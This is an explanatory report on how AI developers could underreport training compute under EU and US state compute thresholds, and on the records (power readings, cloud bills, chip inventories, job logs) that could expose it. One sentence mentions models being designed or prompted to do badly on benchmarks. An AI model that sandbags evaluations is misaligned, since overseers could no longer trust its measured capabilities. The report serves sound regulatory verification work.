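# How AI developers could underreport training compute, and what would catch them

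## What developers must report about training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. During training, software feeds the model fragments of text or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The software repeats this until the data or the budget runs out. The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips mostly use. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip performs per second.

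Several laws now attach extra duties to an AI model or its developer when this total exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is useful for this purpose because it correlates with what a model can do, and so with the harm it could cause. It is also easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers could in principle verify it. But Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

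Under all four laws, developers calculate their own training compute. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the result (a regulator, an auditor, a cloud provider or another state), therefore starts with either the developer's figure or no figure.

### Two formulas and an example run

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. The parameter-based formula starts from the model:

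operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token processed in training. Producing the model's prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller terms and is most accurate for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

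The hardware-based formula starts from the machines:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a job achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. In a simplified example that ignores utilisation, Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

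Now take an invented training run, the example run. A developer trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 30 days at 40% utilisation. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour. The two formulas give:

- Parameter-based: 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
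- Hardware-based: 10^4 × (2.592 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based figure is about 15% higher, and the European threshold lies between the two. Both figures are correct, but they differ in whether they include repeated calculations. The 40% utilisation in the example run counts every operation the chips performed for the job, including repeats. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later, and it may also redo work after a crash. The parameter-based formula leaves these repeats out. The hardware-based figure would fall to 9.0 × 10^24 if utilisation were 34.7%, which is roughly what an engineer would quote for this run after excluding the repeats. A utilisation figure is therefore of little use unless its author states whether it includes repeated calculations.

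Small changes in the inputs can move the run across the threshold. The hardware-based figure reaches 10^25 at 38.6% utilisation, and the parameter-based figure reaches it at 16.7 trillion tokens. The two methods also give results on opposite sides of the American threshold of 10^26 if the run is ten times larger. With a trillion parameters and 100,000 chips, the parameter-based figure is 9.0 × 10^25 and the hardware-based figure is 1.04 × 10^26.

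When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for counting training compute. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that accept both approaches. The guidelines require an estimate accurate to within 30%, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick.

### The European Union: notification above the line, documentation below it

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the act's word for the developer in most cases) can try to rebut this presumption. If it stands, the model belongs to the class "with systemic risk", and the provider must assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.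 Recital 111, part of the act's preamble, broadly describes the cumulative total as including pre-training (the long main run on general data), fine-tuning (later, narrower training) and the generation of synthetic data (material that models produce for use in training).

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The second trigger exists because providers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, according to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Orrick notes that the Commission's guidelines also state that notification may be due before training is complete.

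In the example run, a developer that reserves 10,000 chips for 30 days and expects 40% utilisation has a hardware-based forecast above 10^25 before the first day. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the Commission, discusses putting the notification point at this stage, when a developer commits resources to pre-training. It also finds that providers need more clarity about how certain a forecast must be before the notification period begins. Until they have it, two developers with identical plans could notify months apart, each believing it had complied. To determine whether a notification came late, a verifier needs the training plan and the chip reservation as well as the final logs.

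Article 52 requires a provider to submit "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". It does not explicitly ask for a FLOP figure, but it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate that a model has passed a numerical threshold without giving a figure. The provider may also argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the requirement. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that no provider has reported, it may designate the model as such. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so a rival or an employee can see when one is missing.

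A developer that estimates its training run at below 10^25 FLOP sends no notification, but it must still record a compute figure. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. On the lower estimate, the example run used about 90 times that much compute. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) says the documentation must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

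For a model just under the threshold, an understated compute figure would appear in the technical documentation. The training time and energy consumption recorded there could help check it. But a provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used, in which case the energy and compute entries will agree even if both are wrong.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The threshold may change, as the Commission describes it as under review. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

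### California, New York and Illinois: a threshold without a figure

The American laws use training compute differently. It decides who is covered, and after that it drops out of sight.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward rather than by example) or other material modification. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, have heavier duties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*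 (2026) lists six main obligations, none of which is a duty to file a compute figure: a published safety framework, regular risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, a transparency report for each model, incident reports, an internal channel for whistleblowers, and notice to employees of their rights.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which closely tracks the Californian law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the 10^26 threshold and counts the same later modifications. A company is a frontier developer once it has begun to train such a model, if it "has used, or intends to use"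 that much computing power. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, but it need not state training compute. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, giving their names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, but this need not state training compute either.

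Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill printed before final passage, has the same threshold and nearly the same transparency report and disclosure statement, again without a compute figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept closely to the other two states' definitions and thresholds. The law also adds a yearly independent audit for large developers.

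New York and Illinois could still require developers to report training compute without passing new legislation. Under both bills, the disclosure statement must contain all the information that the responsible state office requires. The New York office may also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation.

Until one of them does, a developer that believes its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations publishes nothing and files nothing under these laws. Any understatement is then implied by the missing framework and disclosure statement, and a verifier has no figure to test. The rules against false statements may not cover an understated compute figure. The New York and Illinois bills forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's own framework, and they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable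 under the circumstances. On a plain reading, a wrong compute figure breaks that rule only if it also misleads about one of those subjects. False information in the disclosure statement is a separate violation, which would matter if the form ever required a compute figure.

Few developers are affected so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government of models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later order set up a voluntary federal regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold.

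### Error, avoidance and falsehood

Suppose the developer of the example run reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It could have arrived at that number in at least four ways, and the law treats them differently.

A reported figure of 9.0 × 10^24 could be an honest error. An engineer restarts the job after a crash, the monitoring software loses the four days before the restart, and the staff multiply by 26 days instead of 30. The figure could also be a lawful low estimate, since the parameter-based formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 for this run and the European guidelines accept that approach. Or the developer could have lawfully stopped training after 26 days to stay below 10^25, in which case the hardware-based figure really is 9.0 × 10^24. Finally, it could be a false statement, if the developer knows that the run took 30 days and writes 26.

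A verifier can use the cluster's job log to show that the reported figure is wrong in both the honest error and the false statement. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs evidence of what the developer knew, such as an internal draft with the correct figure or a message asking someone to change it. The developer that stopped early reported a true figure, so no log will contradict it, and regulators who dislike that result would need to change the threshold. The dispute over the low estimate is about method, and a verifier can settle it only if the developer discloses its formula and inputs.

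There are seven ways a developer can end up reporting too low a figure for training compute, or no figure where the law requires one. Some of them can be either lawful or fraudulent, depending on the form they take.

- A developer presents the lower of two defensible estimates as the size of the run, while the inputs to the other formula give a higher total.
- A developer leaves a stage of the work, such as generating synthetic data, out of the total as legally irrelevant, while its job logs show that the stage fed the finished model.
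- A developer states a utilisation or token count that is too low, and the performance logs or dataset records show the higher one.
- A developer, by compute structuring (splitting or altering workloads so that none appears to cross a threshold), presents one training run as several unrelated jobs under different accounts or companies, while ownership records and files passed between the jobs connect them.
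- A developer books training as research, evaluation or inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), and scheduler logs or power readings show a different kind of workload.
- A developer omits chip-hours that it used in a foreign or borrowed data centre, although the host's invoices and access logs record them.
- A developer leaves a whole cluster out of its declarations, and chip sales records, electricity supply or an employee's account reveals it.

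## Why a developer would understate, overstate or blur its compute

Investors and engineers, as well as regulators, pay attention to compute figures. Investors may see a large figure as a sign of ambition, and engineers may see a small one as a sign of skill, so a developer can have reasons to give different figures to different people, or to give none. Outsiders can rarely observe a developer's motive and have to infer it from who stands to gain, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about the figures.

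### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 37 billion) to process each token. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gave the chip-hours for training on NVIDIA's H800 chips:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
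|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek calculated the dollar amounts by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price, rather than taking them from bills. It said the total excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series, which reasons at length before answering, to teach V3. The table doesn't list the compute spent on that model, an omission that is easier to miss.

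Outsiders checked the reported chip-hours against the size of the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute, applied the parameter-based formula to 37 billion parameters and the reported 14.8 trillion tokens and got 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The reported chip-hours therefore imply a low utilisation, about 23% without counting repeated calculations. If DeepSeek had used twice as many chip-hours for the same job, its utilisation would have been under 12%, which is harder to believe. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general model of training costs and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number.

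Neither check is an audit. Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, but Epoch AI had to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had understated its tokens and its chip-hours in the same proportion, the two figures would still agree.

Most of the confusion came from what readers thought the figure covered. When V3 came out, the software developer Simon Willison took the total to mean that a company could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is a fair description of the final run. But investors later compared the figure with much larger sums quoted by the heads of American AI companies, and Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that nobody outside those companies knows what their sums included.

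The main challenge came in January 2025, when the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. It argued that quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 was like quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. The Deccan Herald then made the opposite mistake when it reported that SemiAnalysis had found the cost to be much higher than $6 million. The higher figure it gave, $1.3 billion, was its number for DeepSeek's entire spending on servers.

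V3's small training run is compatible with a large fleet. Its chip-hours would take 57 days on 2,048 chips, the size of the cluster DeepSeek described. A fleet of 50,000 chips would supply about 438 million chip-hours in a year, and V3 would account for 0.6% of them. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shared its chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two companies used them for trading, research and inference as well as training.

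DeepSeek later published an even smaller number. Jacobs reports in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* that the company gave this figure in a *Nature* paper, for training R1 on 512 H800 chips. It cannot include the pre-training of V3, the model R1 builds on, which cost $5.3 million by DeepSeek's own account. Someone who sees only the R1 figure could underestimate the combined cost by a factor of about 20, even if everything DeepSeek said is true.

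### Who might want a low figure, and who a high one

If DeepSeek underreported V3's training compute, it was probably not to stay below a compute threshold, since the true total would have to be three times the reported one to reach even the European threshold. A reputation for efficiency is a more plausible motive. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

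Export controls are another possible motive. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with an earlier version of the rules. A large compute total can reveal that a company has more or better chips than it could have bought legally. When the original R1 paper gave no compute figure, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left it out because it would have shown that the company had more chips than its public image suggested. This is a guess about intent, and later estimates give it little support. Epoch AI put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, which would not require an unusually large fleet of chips. But Patel and colleagues were also thinking of the compute needed to generate synthetic data, which a narrow figure could leave out.

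Public concern about energy gives developers another reason to prefer low compute figures, because outsiders can use training compute to estimate electricity use. The evidence for this is mostly that companies don't disclose their environmental impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 10 of 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their main model. Meta did disclose emissions for Llama 4, reporting 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the electricity grids where it trained the model, and zero after counting the clean energy it buys to match its consumption. Each figure follows from its own accounting method, but a reader who sees only the second will get a very different impression.

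Investors and recruits give developers reasons to overstate their compute. Creative Strategies argues that the heads of American AI companies funded by venture capital benefit from citing the largest plausible training cost. This is one analyst's opinion, but a company raising billions for chips does have to explain why it needs them. Customers may also take a large training run as a sign of a capable model. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek advertised unrestricted access to tens of thousands of chips when hiring, while its technical report described a cluster of 2,048. Both figures could be accurate, since the smaller one covers a single training run rather than the whole fleet. But a company that gave recruits the larger figure and a regulator only the smaller one would still have to explain what the remaining chips were doing.

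### The record of disclosure

Most developers have chosen to publish nothing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items. Nine of these concern compute, including the total for the final run, the total with experiments, the hardware, and the energy used. Companies met 26% of the compute items on average in the third edition, published in December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated that edition as current in October 2026.

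| Company | Compute items met, out of nine |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

The four companies with one point earned it by naming whose data centres they used. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of the final run. Wan and colleagues note that disclosure was poorest for the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute.

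Some companies have become less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 edition but gave no total in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100, partly because the researchers made several items stricter. The index scored each company's main model as of May 2025, so it does not cover the frontier models of 2026.

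Developers have disclosed more about the training compute of some models that anyone can download. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects published training figures, including about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, and 2.1 million for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI can therefore publish such a figure when it chooses to, but it scored zero on compute in the index, where its entry was the closed model o3.

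The usefulness of these figures to an outsider depends on what other details are published with them. Apertus is a dense model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, so the parameter-based formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a reader can check against the chip-hours. The guide lists no token count for gpt-oss, and an estimate from its 2.1 million chip-hours depends on the assumed utilisation. At the example run's peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the estimate is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 3.0 × 10^24 at 40%. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, the guide gives chip-hours only for the reinforcement learning stage.

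Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep compute secret because they see it as a competitive advantage. They also argue that secrecy is a choice, since IBM disclosed everything the index asked about how it built its model. But IBM's disclosures were for a model with 8 billion parameters, and a company with a much larger model may have more to lose by helping its rivals.

Liability is a more direct reason for secrecy about data than about compute. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, also attribute secrecy about data to competition and the wish to avoid liability. But a compute figure can also reveal information about data that might be useful to a copyright holder's lawyer. Anyone who knows that the example run used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP on 100 billion parameters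 can calculate that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens.

A developer that keeps its compute secret from the public is not necessarily deceiving a regulator. The index measures only what companies publish, so a company that scores zero on compute could still have an accurate total in the technical documentation it keeps for the AI Office.

The cost of a final run also reveals little about total spending, because its share of the total varies widely among the few companies that disclose their costs. IBM estimated that it spent $10 million on its model in all, including $2 million on the final pre-training run. Writer put its total at $7–8 million, including about $6 million for what Wan and colleagues count as the final run. DeepSeek's V3 would have cost about $28 million in all if its final run took the same share of the total as IBM's, and about $7 million if it took the same share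 as Writer's.

### Who would gain from understating

For the largest developers, the risks of understating a frontier model's compute seem to outweigh the benefits. The handful of models that Crowell & Moring puts above 10^26 operations are all at least ten times over the European threshold, so a developer would have to hide more than 90% of the compute to bring one below it. It would be risking fines and its reputation to avoid duties it may already have accepted, since Blankvoort and colleagues note that some large developers have signed the European code of practice for general-purpose models.

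Signing a code does not guarantee compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the training data summaries that European law already required, though the Commission could not yet enforce the rule. However, these companies withheld information openly, which is different from submitting a false figure.

A developer's incentives change when its compute is close to a threshold. On the hardware-based estimate, the developer of the example run could report a figure below 10^25 FLOP by leaving out less than 4% of its compute. An estimate 30% too low, the most the European guidelines tolerate, would bring any run of up to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP below the threshold. A developer in this range can therefore avoid the extra duties with an error small enough to look innocent. Such developers are not necessarily minor. In a joint article with writers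 from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that training a model to reason adds more capability per operation than further pre-training does, so a future model could stay below a threshold and still outperform those the threshold was meant to cover.

A developer under export controls may want to understate a run of any size, because the true total could reveal that it used more chips than it lawfully bought. If its lawful purchases could have supplied only half of the compute, an honest figure would lead investigators to ask where the rest came from, and the answer might be smuggled chips or a data centre abroad.

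The motive to hide compute would be strongest under a cap, such as the proposed limits on the compute a company may use for AI research. Once the developer of the example run is below the threshold, it gains nothing by hiding more compute. A company at its cap, however, could use every chip-hour it hid for more research, and it would have a further reason to hide compute if it suspected its rivals of doing the same.

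## The records and measurements a verifier can compare

Most inputs to the two formulas for training compute leave traces in other records, which a verifier can compare with the developer's declaration and with each other.

Erben and colleagues' first proposal for checking declared runs is to make such comparisons. A developer would report its compute by both formulas, and the regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used. If the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, the regulator would have evidence of non-compliance and could ask for the inputs. But that test is far too coarse for a run close to a threshold. The two estimates for the example run differ by 15%, and Erben and colleagues accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

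They also acknowledge a more serious weakness, which also limited the outside checks on DeepSeek. A developer that falsifies its numbers consistently will pass, so the value of a record depends heavily on who keeps it.

| Evidence, most independent first | Who keeps it | What it should show for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | The utility | About 10 GWh |
| Cloud bills and contracts | The cloud provider | About 7.2 million chip-hours |
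| Chip inventory | The chips' owner, with sales records at the manufacturer | 10,000 chips |
| Finished model | The developer, or anyone if it is public | 100 billion parameters |
| Cluster job logs | The developer | 30 days, 15 trillion tokens, 40% utilisation |

This order applies to a developer that rents its chips in a data centre that gets its power from a utility. A developer that owns its data centre has no invoice from another company for chip-hours, and one that generates its own power may have no utility meter either.

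### Electricity readings

At an assumed 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, the 10,000 chips of the example run draw 14 MW, or 10.1 GWh over 30 days. The utility meters this electricity to charge for it and has no obvious reason to help a developer understate its compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, reports that the European Union also requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing capacity to report their energy consumption. The example cluster far exceeds that threshold, but a yearly total for a site would not separate one training run from everything else that ran there.

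Chips also report their own power use, but less reliably. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared readings from NVIDIA's monitoring tool with those from an external meter for nine workloads. When the researchers ran each workload once and accepted the tool's numbers, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. A more careful procedure cut the average error to about 5%. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives the same 5% margin for steady loads on NVIDIA's H100 chip. A month of training is a fairly steady load, so the smaller error is more relevant, but these readings pass through software that the developer may control.

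Converting electricity use into a count of operations adds more error than the meter does. If the true figure were 1.2 kW per chip, 10.1 GWh would correspond to 8.4 million chip-hours, and at 1.6 kW, to 6.3 million. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours give 1.2 × 10^25 and 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. A verifier cannot read utilisation directly off the meter, because power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues suggest that calibrating the measurements for a particular device could help.

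Daily readings avoid some of this difficulty. If the developer falsely reports 26 days instead of 30, the reported days would account for 8.7 GWh of electricity, but the daily readings would show the site drawing about 14 MW for another four days. A verifier could notice this without knowing the exact power per chip.

The meter would not show what the chips were doing in those four days. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as training. Researchers have since begun to study much faster measurements, which don't appear on an ordinary electricity bill. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings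 a second. Training repeats the same sequence of steps, so its power use rises and falls at a regular frequency, while the power use of the modelled inference workload does not. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates the same problem using the current supplied to the chips.

### Cloud bills and contracts

To bill a customer, a cloud provider has to know which machines the customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues examined privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 to find out what else providers record.

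Billing data is the most dependable, because providers already record the hardware configuration and hours of use, and customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. Providers also measure a cluster's power consumption and the traffic between its servers to keep the service running. Some record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are, although this is difficult when a customer rents bare machines and runs all its own software. A customer could change its workload to distort these measurements, but Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually make the workload less efficient. Providers generally cannot see a customer's code, data or training settings, because they design their services to keep these private.

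For the example run, the bill should show 10,000 chips for 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Multiplying by the peak rate gives a maximum of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%, excluding repeated calculations, so the run would have used between 5.2 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold is in the middle of that range, so the bill's precise count of chip-hours gives too rough an estimate of operations to show whether the run crossed it.

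A bill can also overstate how much the chips were used, since customers pay for reserved machines whether or not they use them. If the developer had reserved the cluster for 90 days and trained for 30, the contract would show 21.6 million chip-hours. Provider records of chip activity would exclude the idle time, but Heim and colleagues treat even measured activity as an upper bound on training compute, because some of the operations may have been unrelated to the training run.

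A provider can try to work out what a customer's operations were for by classifying the workloads. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers behind such studies had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations. A 5% error rate may also be too high when each false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they are running, and that providers test the declaration and follow up when the result is unclear.

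These checks work best when the cloud provider is independent of the developer. Many leading developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company, and Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider within the same company may have an incentive to collude. For these cases, they suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Even an independent provider sees only the chips it rents out, so it could miss part of a training run split between several providers.

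Erben and colleagues also propose using cloud records to check declared runs, but they expect legal difficulties because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof. This would help an honest developer settle a dispute, but a developer that had underreported would presumably not request the records.

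### Chip inventories

An inventory lists how many chips of each type a company has and where they are. The company keeps the list, but manufacturers and resellers have their own records of the chips they sold it. Counting chips is easier than estimating utilisation. Most errors are likely to come from chips that have failed, changed owners or never been installed.

The chip inventory for the example run sets only an upper limit on training compute. In a year, 10,000 chips can supply 87.6 million chip-hours, or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is enough for 12 runs of the same size, but the developer could instead have used all the chips to serve customers.

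A low ceiling is more informative. A developer with fewer than about 800 of these chips could not reach 10^25 FLOP within a year at 40% utilisation. A verifier could therefore rule out a run above the European threshold without seeing the logs, provided that the inventory was complete and the developer had not rented chips elsewhere.

Governments could compile inventories too, but they would miss clusters below whatever minimum size they set. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. The example cluster has a tenth of that peak, 10^19 FLOP/s, yet would reach the European threshold in 29 days. Ansari thinks a registry that tracks individual chips from factory to disposal is feasible in the near term, with engineering work but no fundamental research.

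*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a chip inventory could help rule out a prohibited training run. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and a verifier would check the entries. The data centre would then show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for such a run. This requires very complete records. If the owner of the 10,000 chips accounted for 80 million chip-hours in a year, the remaining 7.6 million would still be enough for the whole example run. To exclude a run above 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the owner would have to account for at least 92% of the total, and more if an unrecorded run could have been more efficient.

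### Properties of the finished model

A trained model is a file of parameters, also called weights. Anyone with the file can count them, and the example model has 100 billion, as its developer declared. For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier also needs the number of parameters used for each token, which is normally in the design files published with an open model. With a closed model, the verifier depends on the developer for access and may need to check that the file it receives is the model customers use.

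The file does not reveal how many tokens the developer trained on. It would be the same size after 17 trillion tokens as after 15 trillion, even though the extra two trillion would take the parameter-based figure over the European threshold. Anyone comparing models' training compute therefore has to find the token counts elsewhere. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, takes other models' counts from public reports. For Qwen3.5, a family of open models, it assumes the 36 trillion tokens reported for the previous generation, Qwen3.

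A model's performance is less direct evidence of its training compute. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, training data and compute increase. Erben and colleagues suggest using this relationship to estimate pre-training compute from benchmark scores. They think these estimates could be useful for spot checks on models declared to be clearly below the threshold, and making them would require no confidential information.

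The estimate would be rough, though, because a strong result could come from better data and algorithms rather than hidden compute. A weak result wouldn't rule out hidden compute either, because developers can design or prompt models to do badly on benchmarks, as Erben and colleagues note. An unexpectedly high score might justify asking for the developer's records, but it could hardly replace them.

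### Cluster job logs

Bills, inventories and electricity readings put an upper limit on how much computing a developer could have done, because every job needs chips and power. They don't show what the computing was for, because a chip-hour appears on an invoice the same way whether the chip was training a model or answering customers' questions.

Job logs can fill this gap. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records which job ran on which machines and when. The training software records the tokens processed, the speed and the points at which it saved the model. For the example run, the logs should show 15 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 580 tokens per second for each chip. If the logs are genuine, the error in the resulting compute figure is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the simple parameter-based formula and a more detailed calculation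 differed by about 6%.

But the developer's own staff and software produce the logs. Someone can give a training job a misleading name or delete an entry, and a verifier who sees only the logs may not notice. Suppose again that the developer declares 26 days instead of 30. Its log would account for 6.24 million chip-hours, but the cloud bill would show 7.2 million. The developer could reply that a different job used the other 0.96 million, but it would then have to produce a log of that job that matched the electricity readings.

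A verifier can also compare the job log with records of hardware repairs. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would have one about every five hours, or about 144 in 30 days. If four days were missing from the job log, about 19 failures in the repair records would have no matching job.

A verifier needs access to detailed logs to make this comparison. Erben and colleagues think it would be impractical for developers to submit logs for every chip, and suggest that regulators consider accepting the average utilisation, the average number of chips and the total running time. Averages like these are reasonable for routine reports, but the developer would need to keep the detailed logs in case of an investigation.

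Genuine logs also have limits. When one chip works on two jobs at once, current tools cannot divide its utilisation between them. If the developer declares the right number of chip-hours but too low a utilisation, the bill and the electricity reading will both match the declared hours, so the verifier must look for the discrepancy in the performance records.

A verifier could check parts of the log by experiment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running parts of declared workloads in a data centre that all sides trust. If the same code reached 700 tokens per second on the same type of chip, the developer would have to explain why its log showed 580.

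### Hardware attestation

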